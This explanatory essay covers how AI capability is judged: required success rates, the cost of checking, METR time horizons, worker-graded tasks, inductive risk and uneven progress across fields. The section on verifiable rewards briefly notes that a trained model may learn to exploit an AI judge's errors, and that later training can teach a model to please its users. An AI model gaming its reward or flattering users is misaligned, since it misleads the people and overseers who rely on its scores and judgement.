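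The new standard also has to apply to both people and machines. If passing the bar exam no longer shows that a model has legal skill, then the critic must either trust the exam less as a measure of young lawyers or explain why it measures skill in them but not in the model. Such an explanation often exists. Few people can pass the exam without learning a good deal of law they can use, whereas a model may have seen many similar questions. But the critic has to give the explanation and show that it is true of that model.

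Anyone who revises a standard should set the new one before the next result arrives. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. According to the AGI Society, Marcus referred to that list when he answered Huang in September 2026. Because the list already existed, he could not tailor the tasks to Astra's weaknesses, and he will find it hard to disown them if a later model succeeds. The research intern had a date and a rough task length set in advance, but no success rate, so its builder could choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

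Finally, a person who changes a standard has to withdraw the earlier verdicts that depended on it. Hofstadter gave up his view of chess and said so, although he added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker. That is consistent, since a human champion can't search millions of positions a second and has to win by other means. A sceptic who no longer counts mathematics as a sign of understanding should likewise stop citing old failures at mathematics as proof that models lacked it. The same rule applies to enthusiasts' forecasts. Anyone who now defines AGI as work done at a computer has narrowed the old goal, and can't count Minsky's 1970 prediction as fulfilled until a machine can also do the physical work it included, such as greasing a car.

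## How reliable must AI be to count as good enough?

Two people can agree on how often an AI system succeeds and still disagree about whether it is good enough, even if neither has changed their standards. If the system gets four jobs in five right, a shopkeeper may be happy to use it to draft product descriptions, because a bad one does little harm, while an accountant may refuse to use it for tax returns, because a wrong figure can bring a fine and lose a client. The success rate each person needs depends on how much they value a success, a failure and the alternative to using the system, and can be calculated from those values with simple algebra.

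### The required success rate

Suppose someone is deciding whether to hand a task to an AI system and use the result without checking it. The system succeeds with probability p. A success is worth V, and an unnoticed failure causes a loss of L. Fees and the time spent writing instructions amount to c whether or not the system succeeds. Without AI, the person would do the task another way or leave it undone, for a net value of B.

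Delegating the task then has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)L − c. It beats the alternative when that figure is greater than B, which means that

p > (B + L + c) / (V + L)

Suppose V is 100, B is 40 and c is 5 for both the shopkeeper and the accountant. If an unnoticed failure costs the shopkeeper 10, the required success rate is 55/110, or 50%. If it costs the accountant 1,000, the required rate is 1,045/1,100, or 95%. A system that succeeds 80% of the time is worth 73 per task to the shopkeeper, compared with 40 without it, but loses the accountant 125 per task. So if the shopkeeper reports that AI is ready for real work and the accountant reports that it isn't, each is right about their own work.

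The required success rate depends as much on the user's alternative as on the stakes. With L at 10, someone who would otherwise leave the task undone has a B of zero and needs a success rate of only 14%. An expert who does the task quickly and well, with a B of 70, needs 77%. This may be one reason experts are often less impressed by a system than beginners, even when both judge its output correctly. If B + c exceeds V, the required rate is above 100%, and even a perfect system isn't worth using.

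The formula treats L as an average, so a system with rare but ruinous failures can be a worse choice than one that fails more often but harmlessly. It also assumes that people care only about the average result. If one large loss would bankrupt a small firm, the firm should require higher reliability than the formula gives.

### The cost of checking

Now suppose the user checks every result, the check catches every error, and the user does the task in the usual way whenever the AI has failed. Let c be 20, covering both the AI and the checking. The expected value becomes pV + (1 − p)B − c, and delegating pays when

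p > c / (V − B)

With the same V and B, the required success rate is 20/60, or one third. L no longer affects the result because the checks catch every failure. The accountant needed a 95% success rate without checks, but with them can profit from a system that fails more than half the time.

Checking isn't always worthwhile. At an 80% success rate, a checked task is worth 68 to either the shopkeeper or the accountant. The shopkeeper does better without checks, gaining 73 per task, but the accountant would lose 125. If the system improves to 99%, the accountant also does slightly better without checks, gaining 84 per task instead of 79.

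Real checks also miss errors, so L matters again. If the accountant's check catches only nine in ten errors, the required success rate rises from a third to 76%. People who say "just check the output" assume that checks are cheap and reliable, while people who say an unreliable system is useless assume that checks are expensive and unreliable.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured how long people took to check AI work in a small experiment at METR. They gave three models from 2024 a handful of real problems from METR's own code. The people who maintained that code graded the results as they would a colleague's work, taking an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt. Outside contractors took 8 minutes. The two groups also differed in how long they took to fix the problems themselves. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor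 81 minutes.

If a success saves all the time a person would have spent on the fix, the break-even success rate is the checking time divided by the fixing time. For that problem, it is roughly 70% for the maintainer and 10% for the contractor. Both figures are probably too high, since easy problems took less time than average to grade. But the contractors, who stood to save the most time, were also worse at judging whether the model had succeeded. Their grades correlated with one another at only 0.5 to 0.6, compared with about 0.9 among maintainers, so they could not safely rely on the 10% figure.

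In METR's main set of tasks, the computing for more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert's time would have cost. Most of c is therefore likely to be human attention, so a fall in the price of AI won't reduce c much.

### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Many tasks consist of steps that must all go right. Suppose an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects its errors along the way. It would then complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete the task 80% of the time, the system would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

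A common argument uses this arithmetic to conclude that language models must fail at long tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument to 2023 work by Nouha Dziri, Yann LeCun and others. The argument assumes that the system doesn't correct its errors. If the system instead checks each step, catches 90% of its errors and retries those steps once, its success rate for all 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

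Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues sorted samples of failed runs by cause, they found that an early version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. But recovery depends on feedback. Without something like a test to run, all the models in the study often had difficulty telling whether their solution was correct. The compounding argument is therefore much stronger for a long task in which errors don't show until the end than for one in which a program crashes as soon as something is wrong.

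A user can also rerun the whole task, but this helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because failures cluster on particular tasks. With an independent 50% chance each time, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it the same way would do little for the tasks it always failed, so retries alone could not raise its success rate much above two thirds.

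When an AI system attempts the same task repeatedly, it often succeeds every time or fails every time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous in this way. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% should have been.

Clustering helps anyone who can tell in advance which tasks the system will get right. A system that always succeeds on a recognisable half of the work is far more useful than one that succeeds at random half the time, although both score 50%. Clustering also helps explain why users disagree. Someone whose work included only tasks that GPT-5 always solved would have found it nearly perfect, while someone whose work included only tasks it never solved would have found it useless, and trying again would have confirmed both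 impressions.

Retries also help only if someone can pick out the success. If only one of six long reports is good, a person may have to read all six to find it, but a computer can check a formal proof. Suppose each attempt costs $1, including the check, a proof is worth $1,000 however many attempts it takes, and there is no other way to get one. The system then needs a success rate of only 0.1% to break even. One that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts would have a 95% chance of finding a proof within 300 tries.

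A low success rate can also be enough for some harmful uses. An attacker trying to break into a computer system may need to succeed only once. Kwa and colleagues note that a system able to do month-long tasks even half the time could transform society and might be capable of catastrophic harm. Someone assessing danger should therefore care about success rates that would be far too low for running a payroll, because a model too unreliable for that job could still be too dangerous to release.

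### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure relating capability to reliability is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files was a certain kind of script, took a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples, took about an hour. One of the longest tasks, making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, took eight hours.

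METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, or as an estimate where it had no usable timings. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

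The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person would need, not how long a model can work before it breaks down. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to the work. In the experiment with METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so a "one-hour task" may take an insider only a few minutes. A horizon in software also doesn't apply to other work, since METR expects horizons to differ enormously between fields.

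The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, meaning that the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), fall by 0.6 each time the task gets twice as long. The log-odds are zero at 50% and about 1.39 at 80%, so the task has to be halved 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, times to reach 80%. That makes it about five times shorter, which puts the 80% horizon at about 2.4 hours. At 99% the log-odds are about 4.6, which takes 7.7 halvings and gives a horizon of under four minutes.

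A slope of 0.6 is in line with the 2025 results of Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. The curve can be flatter. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling choices, put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours for 50% but only a little over an hour for 80%, which works out at a slope of about 0.4. Extending both curves gives the following:

| Required success rate | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with the slope of Claude Opus 4.6 |
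|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | a little over 1 hour |
| 95% | 24 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| 99% | under 4 minutes | about 20 seconds |

By METR's curve, Opus 4.6 succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take an expert a day and a half, but it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks that take about an hour. An enthusiast could cite the first figure and a sceptic could cite the second while agreeing about what the model can do and differing only about how reliable it needs to be.

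The 99% figures are unreliable because nobody has measured them. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need to see it complete about 300 representative tasks without failure, which is more tasks than METR's whole suite contains. The tasks would also have to be very short, and the scoring almost free of mistakes, since broken tasks or wrong answer keys in 1% of cases would be enough to hide a 99% success rate. For these reasons, METR does not report a 99% horizon.

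The numbers in the bottom row therefore come from the assumed shape of the curve, and there is reason to doubt that shape. A logistic curve with a normal slope implies almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

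Even the 12-hour figure is rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

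The growth rate is more secure, because an error that affects all models equally leaves the trend unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a bias that grew with task difficulty could still distort it. But equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

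The 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 and 207 days. Someone who needs 80% reliability therefore sees the same progress as someone who needs 50%, but later. With a slope of 0.6, the delay is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at one doubling every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. For someone who needs 99%, the delay would be about two and a half years, if the curve held that far. Large gains in capability therefore need not end the argument, because someone with a high bar can correctly deny that AI can do each task for years after someone with a low bar has correctly said it can. Whether the horizons hold for everyday work is a separate dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter at the same 80% success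 rate.

### What workers accept

Most office work, unlike METR's tasks, has no right answer or target score, so someone has to decide what is good enough before anyone can count successes. Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, asked people who do the work. They took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves, and wrote about 12,000 specific examples. They kept only tasks that involve text and for which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example, and workers with experience of the job gave over 60,000 grades.

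The graders scored each response from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the response met the minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits. An 8 meant it was also as good as an average worker's output, and a 9 meant it was better.

| Quality required, with no edits | Share of responses that met it |
|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% |
| As good as an average worker | 49.7% |
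| Better than an average worker | 27% |

The responses and graders are the same in every row, yet one reader could accurately cite the study as showing that AI does most of these tasks, another that it does half, and a third that it usually fails. The quality bar is separate from the required success rate, so a manager has to decide both how good a report must be and how often the system must meet that standard.

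The newest models in the study date from the third quarter of 2025, so its success rates are already old. The rates had been rising quickly. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% minimally sufficient responses in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% about fifteen months later. But at a required success rate of 80%, the longest tasks the models could manage in that period were ones that took a person about five minutes.

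The fall from an hour and a half to five minutes is so large because success hardly depended on task length. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from its average of 60%. If errors had compounded at a constant rate, the success rate would have fallen from 60% to 0.6 to the power 10, or less than 1%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was about four times as steep. They think the type of work most likely explains the difference, since METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with definite answers and theirs are open-ended.

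This is evidence against a general law that AI must fail at long tasks, but it doesn't show that agents can safely work for days. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. So a job that takes a person a day because they have to find documents and talk to colleagues may have been a single writing task for the model. The graders also judged only the final text. A response with an error that an experienced worker would miss counted as a success, even though such an error is the kind of failure that causes the loss L in the formula.

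If the trend continued, models would reach minimally sufficient quality on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. But METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025, which is a reason to think progress could also be faster than this. Either way, a 90% success rate would be more than enough for the shopkeeper, but the accountant would still need to check the work.

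### Do higher stakes call for more evidence?

So far we have treated p as known. In practice people have to estimate it and decide how much evidence is enough to say that a system works. Philosophers of science call the chance of getting this wrong inductive risk. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want more evidence that a drug has no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

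Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a claim, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. By this reasoning, an AI tester should publish p, and the shopkeeper and the accountant should each put it into their own formula. This is good advice where people can follow it, but Rudner had already pointed out that a reported probability is itself a claim that someone has decided to accept.

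Heather Douglas made that objection more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify slides of liver tissue, some of them ambiguous, and experts disagreed about the same slides. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, while counting them as healthy makes it more likely that a real danger is missed. Researchers have to make this choice before they have any probability to report. AI testers face similar choices when they decide whether to pass a nearly correct program, or whether to discard a task that may be broken.

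The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours, and which end a cautious person should plan for depends on the decision. A manager who wants to hand over long jobs should worry that the true horizon is near 5 hours, while an official who wants to know whether the model could carry out a long cyberattack should worry that it is near 66. These different concerns don't justify reporting different intervals.

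A related debate concerns whether stakes affect what a person knows. In a well-known example by the philosopher Keith DeRose, a couple want to pay in their wages on a Friday, but the queue at the bank is long. The husband remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If little depends on it, "I know it's open tomorrow" sounds right. If a large cheque will bounce unless they pay the money in by Monday, the same memory no longer seems enough. DeRose concluded that the standard for "knowing" something is higher in some conversations than in others. Jason Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that the stakes can affect whether the person has knowledge at all. Traditional philosophers reply that the husband either knows in both cases or knows in neither, and that high stakes only make it sensible to double-check.

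Experiments haven't settled the matter. Ángel Pinillos (2012) asked people how many times a student must proofread an essay before knowing that it has no typos. The typical answer was two if little depended on the essay and five if a lot did. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer objected that the pattern stays much the same if you replace "know" with a weaker word such as "guess", so people may just have been saying how many times the student ought to check. David Rose, Edouard Machery and colleagues (2019) gave people in many countries versions of the bank story and found that the stakes made little or no difference to whether they said the character knew.

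"We don't know that AI can do this" is ambiguous in the same way. The accountant may mean that the success rate is probably too low, or that it is probably high enough but a tax return requires more certainty. More test results would answer either complaint, but the second requires many more.

All sides of this debate can accept that different stakes justify different decisions, and different amounts of testing before a decision, but not different estimates of p for the same system on the same tasks. Douglas similarly argues in her later work that values may help to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but can't replace evidence. If a mistake would ruin the accountant's client, that isn't a reason to think the system is probably wrong more than one time in ten. Nor can an investor conclude that AI must be nearly reliable now because it would be worth trillions if it were reliable.

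People with different stakes may still have good reason to expect different success rates, because they do different work. The accountant's returns may be harder than the tax form in a demonstration, in which case p is lower for the accountant. The accountant can test this claim about the tasks by running the system on old returns whose correct answers are known.

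## Why is AI strong in some kinds of work and weak in others?

People who use the same AI system can see very different success rates because they do different work. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 30% of tasks that need judgement, such as deciding which product to build. For someone whose work is four-fifths coding, it succeeds 78% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%). For someone whose work is one-fifth coding, it succeeds 42% of the time. If both need it to succeed at least 60% of the time, the first will say that AI is good enough and the second will say that it isn't. Both are right about their own work, but either would be wrong to assume that everyone else's work is the same.

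Progress won't necessarily make the two people agree. If the system became perfect at coding, the first person's success rate would rise to 86%, but the second's would rise only to 44%. For the second person to reach 60%, the system's success rate on judgement would also have to rise from 30% to 50%. Until then, the second person could correctly report little change in their own work, even after a year of record coding results.

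This unevenness has been known as the "jagged frontier" since 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave realistic tasks to consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use the language model GPT-4. On 18 tasks connected with a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced better work. But on a business case that depended on combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The tasks seemed about equally hard, so the consultants had no easy way to tell where the model would do badly. Later models can do much that GPT-4 couldn't, but their abilities are still uneven.

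### How verifiable rewards work

The main cause is probably how developers train the models. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers improve it through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt gets a score. The training program then makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely and those behind low-scoring attempts less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, but the method can't work without the scores.

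A computer can quickly check and score the results of verifiable tasks, such as writing a program that comes with tests or solving a mathematics problem with a known answer. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward.

In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method that uses scores to change a model. Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times and 4 attempts pass. Each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The method subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure. Training then makes each passing attempt more likely and each failing one less likely, in proportion to these numbers, so it reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

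If all 16 attempts at a problem pass or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will have at least one success in only about 15% of batches of 16. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Mathematics and programming have plenty of problems at every level, from school exercises to open research questions.

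Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek showed how much a model can gain from this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They trained one version of their model with rewards only for correct answers and for using the required format. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Training an AI takes much more human work when a computer can't check the results. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains expert ratings of 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics and decision theory. Even a short critique took an expert 5 to 15 minutes to rate. At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. A large group of computers, by contrast, can run a million short programs and their tests within hours.

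Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but the model they are training may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The dataset includes an example of how this could happen, an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what someone believes. The real problem is in the second premise, since Aunt Dahlia's beliefs can't all be true unless her moral belief is true.

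Three experts gave the failed critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. A model trained with Opus 4 as its judge would have been rewarded for a plausible mistake. Developers train models with human ratings and AI judges, but these scores are noisier than those from checking a mathematics answer or running a software test.

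The timing of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress. On three of them, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. But developers began giving models more computing power per answer at about the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from verifiable rewards.

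### Other causes of uneven ability

Progress on Epoch AI's fourth measure did not speed up, even though a computer can check those results too. The measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on this kind of set-up, but warns that it had too little early data to detect a change reliably. If the suggestion about training is right, automatic checking makes rapid progress possible, but developers still have to choose to pursue it. They have had strong reasons to choose coding, because programmers pay for good tools and better coding speeds up the developers' own research.

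The written record is also better for some kinds of work than for others. Public code often comes with tests and a history of every correction, so a model can learn from both the mistakes and their fixes. A company's decision to drop a product may leave only a short announcement, with no record of the other options or whether the decision was right. Philosophy has a large written record, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it presumably mixes good reasoning with bad, and a model learns to predict both. They add that later training can make a model's judgement worse if it teaches the model to please its users.

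Many tasks depend on information that is missing from the instructions. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted in April 2026 that most benchmark tasks are well-defined and self-contained, unlike much of what people do at work. METR (2026) saw this difference when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested before could do, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. An experienced colleague might have known from past conversations what the team cared about. Giving a model that background may therefore remove some of the weakness, and whatever remains is better evidence of poor judgement.

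AI is also harder to train for physical work, because a developer can't speed up a robot's attempts as easily as a program's, and a failure may break something. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Slow feedback causes similar trouble in office work. A research director may wait a year to learn whether a project was worth starting, and will never learn how the rejected projects would have turned out.

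### Comparing fields in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, measured how uneven progress was. METR estimated 50% time horizons using its own software tasks and data from other benchmarks and Tesla's driving software. Where it had only a model's overall score on a benchmark, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks.

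The leading models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

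The fields in which AI lagged were still improving, and METR found none in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use lagged partly for a mundane reason, since the developers of one of the benchmarks had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could do much of this kind of computer work, so anyone who had concluded in 2025 that language models were unsuited to it would have been wrong.

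The length of a task does not always predict how hard it is for AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The drop was too small for METR to consider a time horizon meaningful for video. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. In these cases, failure at a short or cheap task would have been a poor guide to whether AI would fail at a longer or more expensive one, though people tend to assume that it must.

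The comparison covered little of the work that should be hardest to train AI to do. METR pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always easy to run and score, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The study could therefore show large differences among tasks that are easy to check, but not how far behind AI was on tasks that are hard to check.

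### METR's 2026 tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues began to fill that gap with METR's November 2026 update, which includes tasks that no program can score. Progress on verifiable work was still very fast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models can finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

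The models did worse when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations. A computer can check whether an evaluation runs, but someone has to judge whether it addresses a question worth answering and whether researchers would learn anything new from the result. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently a design could just about meet METR's standard and still not be useful to its staff.

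In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which was also one of five tasks in its September test of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Cooper and colleagues left less room for subjective disagreement by asking raters how well a critique works against a particular argument, not which philosophical theory is true. When experts gave very different ratings, they discussed the case and could add a revised rating. This makes the scores more informative than a vote on whether people have free will, but they still measure how well models match expert judgement, and one person rated almost every critique.

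These results support the view that AI is weaker at judgement than at coding, but they don't show how fast the gap is changing. A doubling time can't be calculated from a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above", and METR had only a few tasks of this kind. The human times for its longer tasks are also mostly estimates. A fair assessment of the evaluation designs would also consider how often METR's researchers would use a human colleague's first draft. OpenAI found a related gap between METR's original tasks and the work OpenAI employees give to models.

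### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest example of how quickly AI can go from weak to strong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that AI still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 was solving problems that only top experts were meant to be able to solve. In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous problems that no person had solved.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Frequent mention is only a proxy for importance, but it is hard to see how the choice of proxy could produce so large a jump.

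Two counts don't support another objection, that AI mainly finds counterexamples. Counterexamples might need more searching than insight, because a single one can refute a general claim, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21%, in a collection of 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

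OpenAI's collection also shows why mathematics suits these models so well. The model produced the 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%, and just over a quarter of the results solved only special cases. Such a low rate is still useful when a computer can pick out the successes. 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

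Failed attempts are also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, including failures, which is little for a problem that mathematicians may have worked on for decades.

AI's success in mathematics does not depend entirely on automatic checking, because models can evidently also write proofs that convince human experts. In a project called First Proof, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard University to grade AI answers to ten difficult problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that, across four AI systems, answers to seven of the ten problems received a passing grade.

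### Does success in mathematics support wider conclusions?

One answer is that mathematics has a combination of advantages that few other kinds of work share: an enormous written record, results that are easy to check, problems that can usually be stated in full, and no need to wait for physical experiments. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a possible world in which AI could, within a few hours, formally prove or disprove anything a human mathematician could have settled in ten years. This would transform mathematics and theoretical computer science while leaving relatively little of the wider economy automated.

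The mathematician Daniel Litt suggested in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's ability may stay uneven even within mathematics. At the time, AI had helped resolve only a few open problems. Results since then show that its strong areas can expand very quickly, but most of the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried are still unsolved.

The opposite answer is that people overestimate how special mathematics is. Finding a new proof takes planning and a sense of which ideas are promising, and these are useful in many other kinds of work. Some evidence suggests that ability carries over. Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general capability were also better at rating philosophical arguments, and METR found that evaluation designs improved within a year. Mathematics can also advance other fields more indirectly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct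 practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, but expected that people who understood the new ideas would eventually find some. The results would then be useful beyond mathematics even if the models' skill did not carry over.

The main question is how much training on verifiable tasks improves work that can't be checked quickly. So far it seems to help, but less than it helps with mathematics or coding. Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason at length before answering, which helps greatly with mathematics, did not typically make them better at rating arguments. Those models date from 2025, so the test needs repeating with newer ones. METR (2026) still saw a gap when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2. It found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

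The 2026 results give sceptics a reason to be careful about calling any weakness permanent, especially if someone might find an easy way to check the work. But they don't show that AI can do a whole job, because many jobs can't be completed without their hardest part. Suppose a project needs both a sound decision about what to build and a working program, and the system again succeeds at the first 30% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If the two are independent, it completes the project 27% of the time. Perfect coding would raise that to only 30%, while making sound decisions 60% of the time would raise it to 54%.

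## Why do benchmark scores and results at work differ?

AI often does worse at work than on benchmarks, even when the benchmark tasks come from real work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of problems that people reported in open-source software projects. A model reads the report and edits the code, and it passes if the edited code passes tests written by the people who fixed the problem. In August 2025 the leading models passed 70% to 75% of the time, but METR thought it unlikely that they could fully resolve three quarters of such problems in practice.

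### What a benchmark leaves out

Benchmark tasks usually have clear goals. One problem METR used was to write a function that cuts text only at the boundaries between visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes stays whole. The instructions gave the function's name and inputs and linked to related code. At work, a programmer might start with only a customer's complaint that names look wrong on a receipt, and would have to work out that this function was needed.

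Employees know things that nobody put in the request, such as a colleague's plan to replace the whole program next month. They pick up unwritten rules about how much code is too much and which shortcuts a reviewer will reject. A benchmark score also leaves out the time someone has to spend checking the result.

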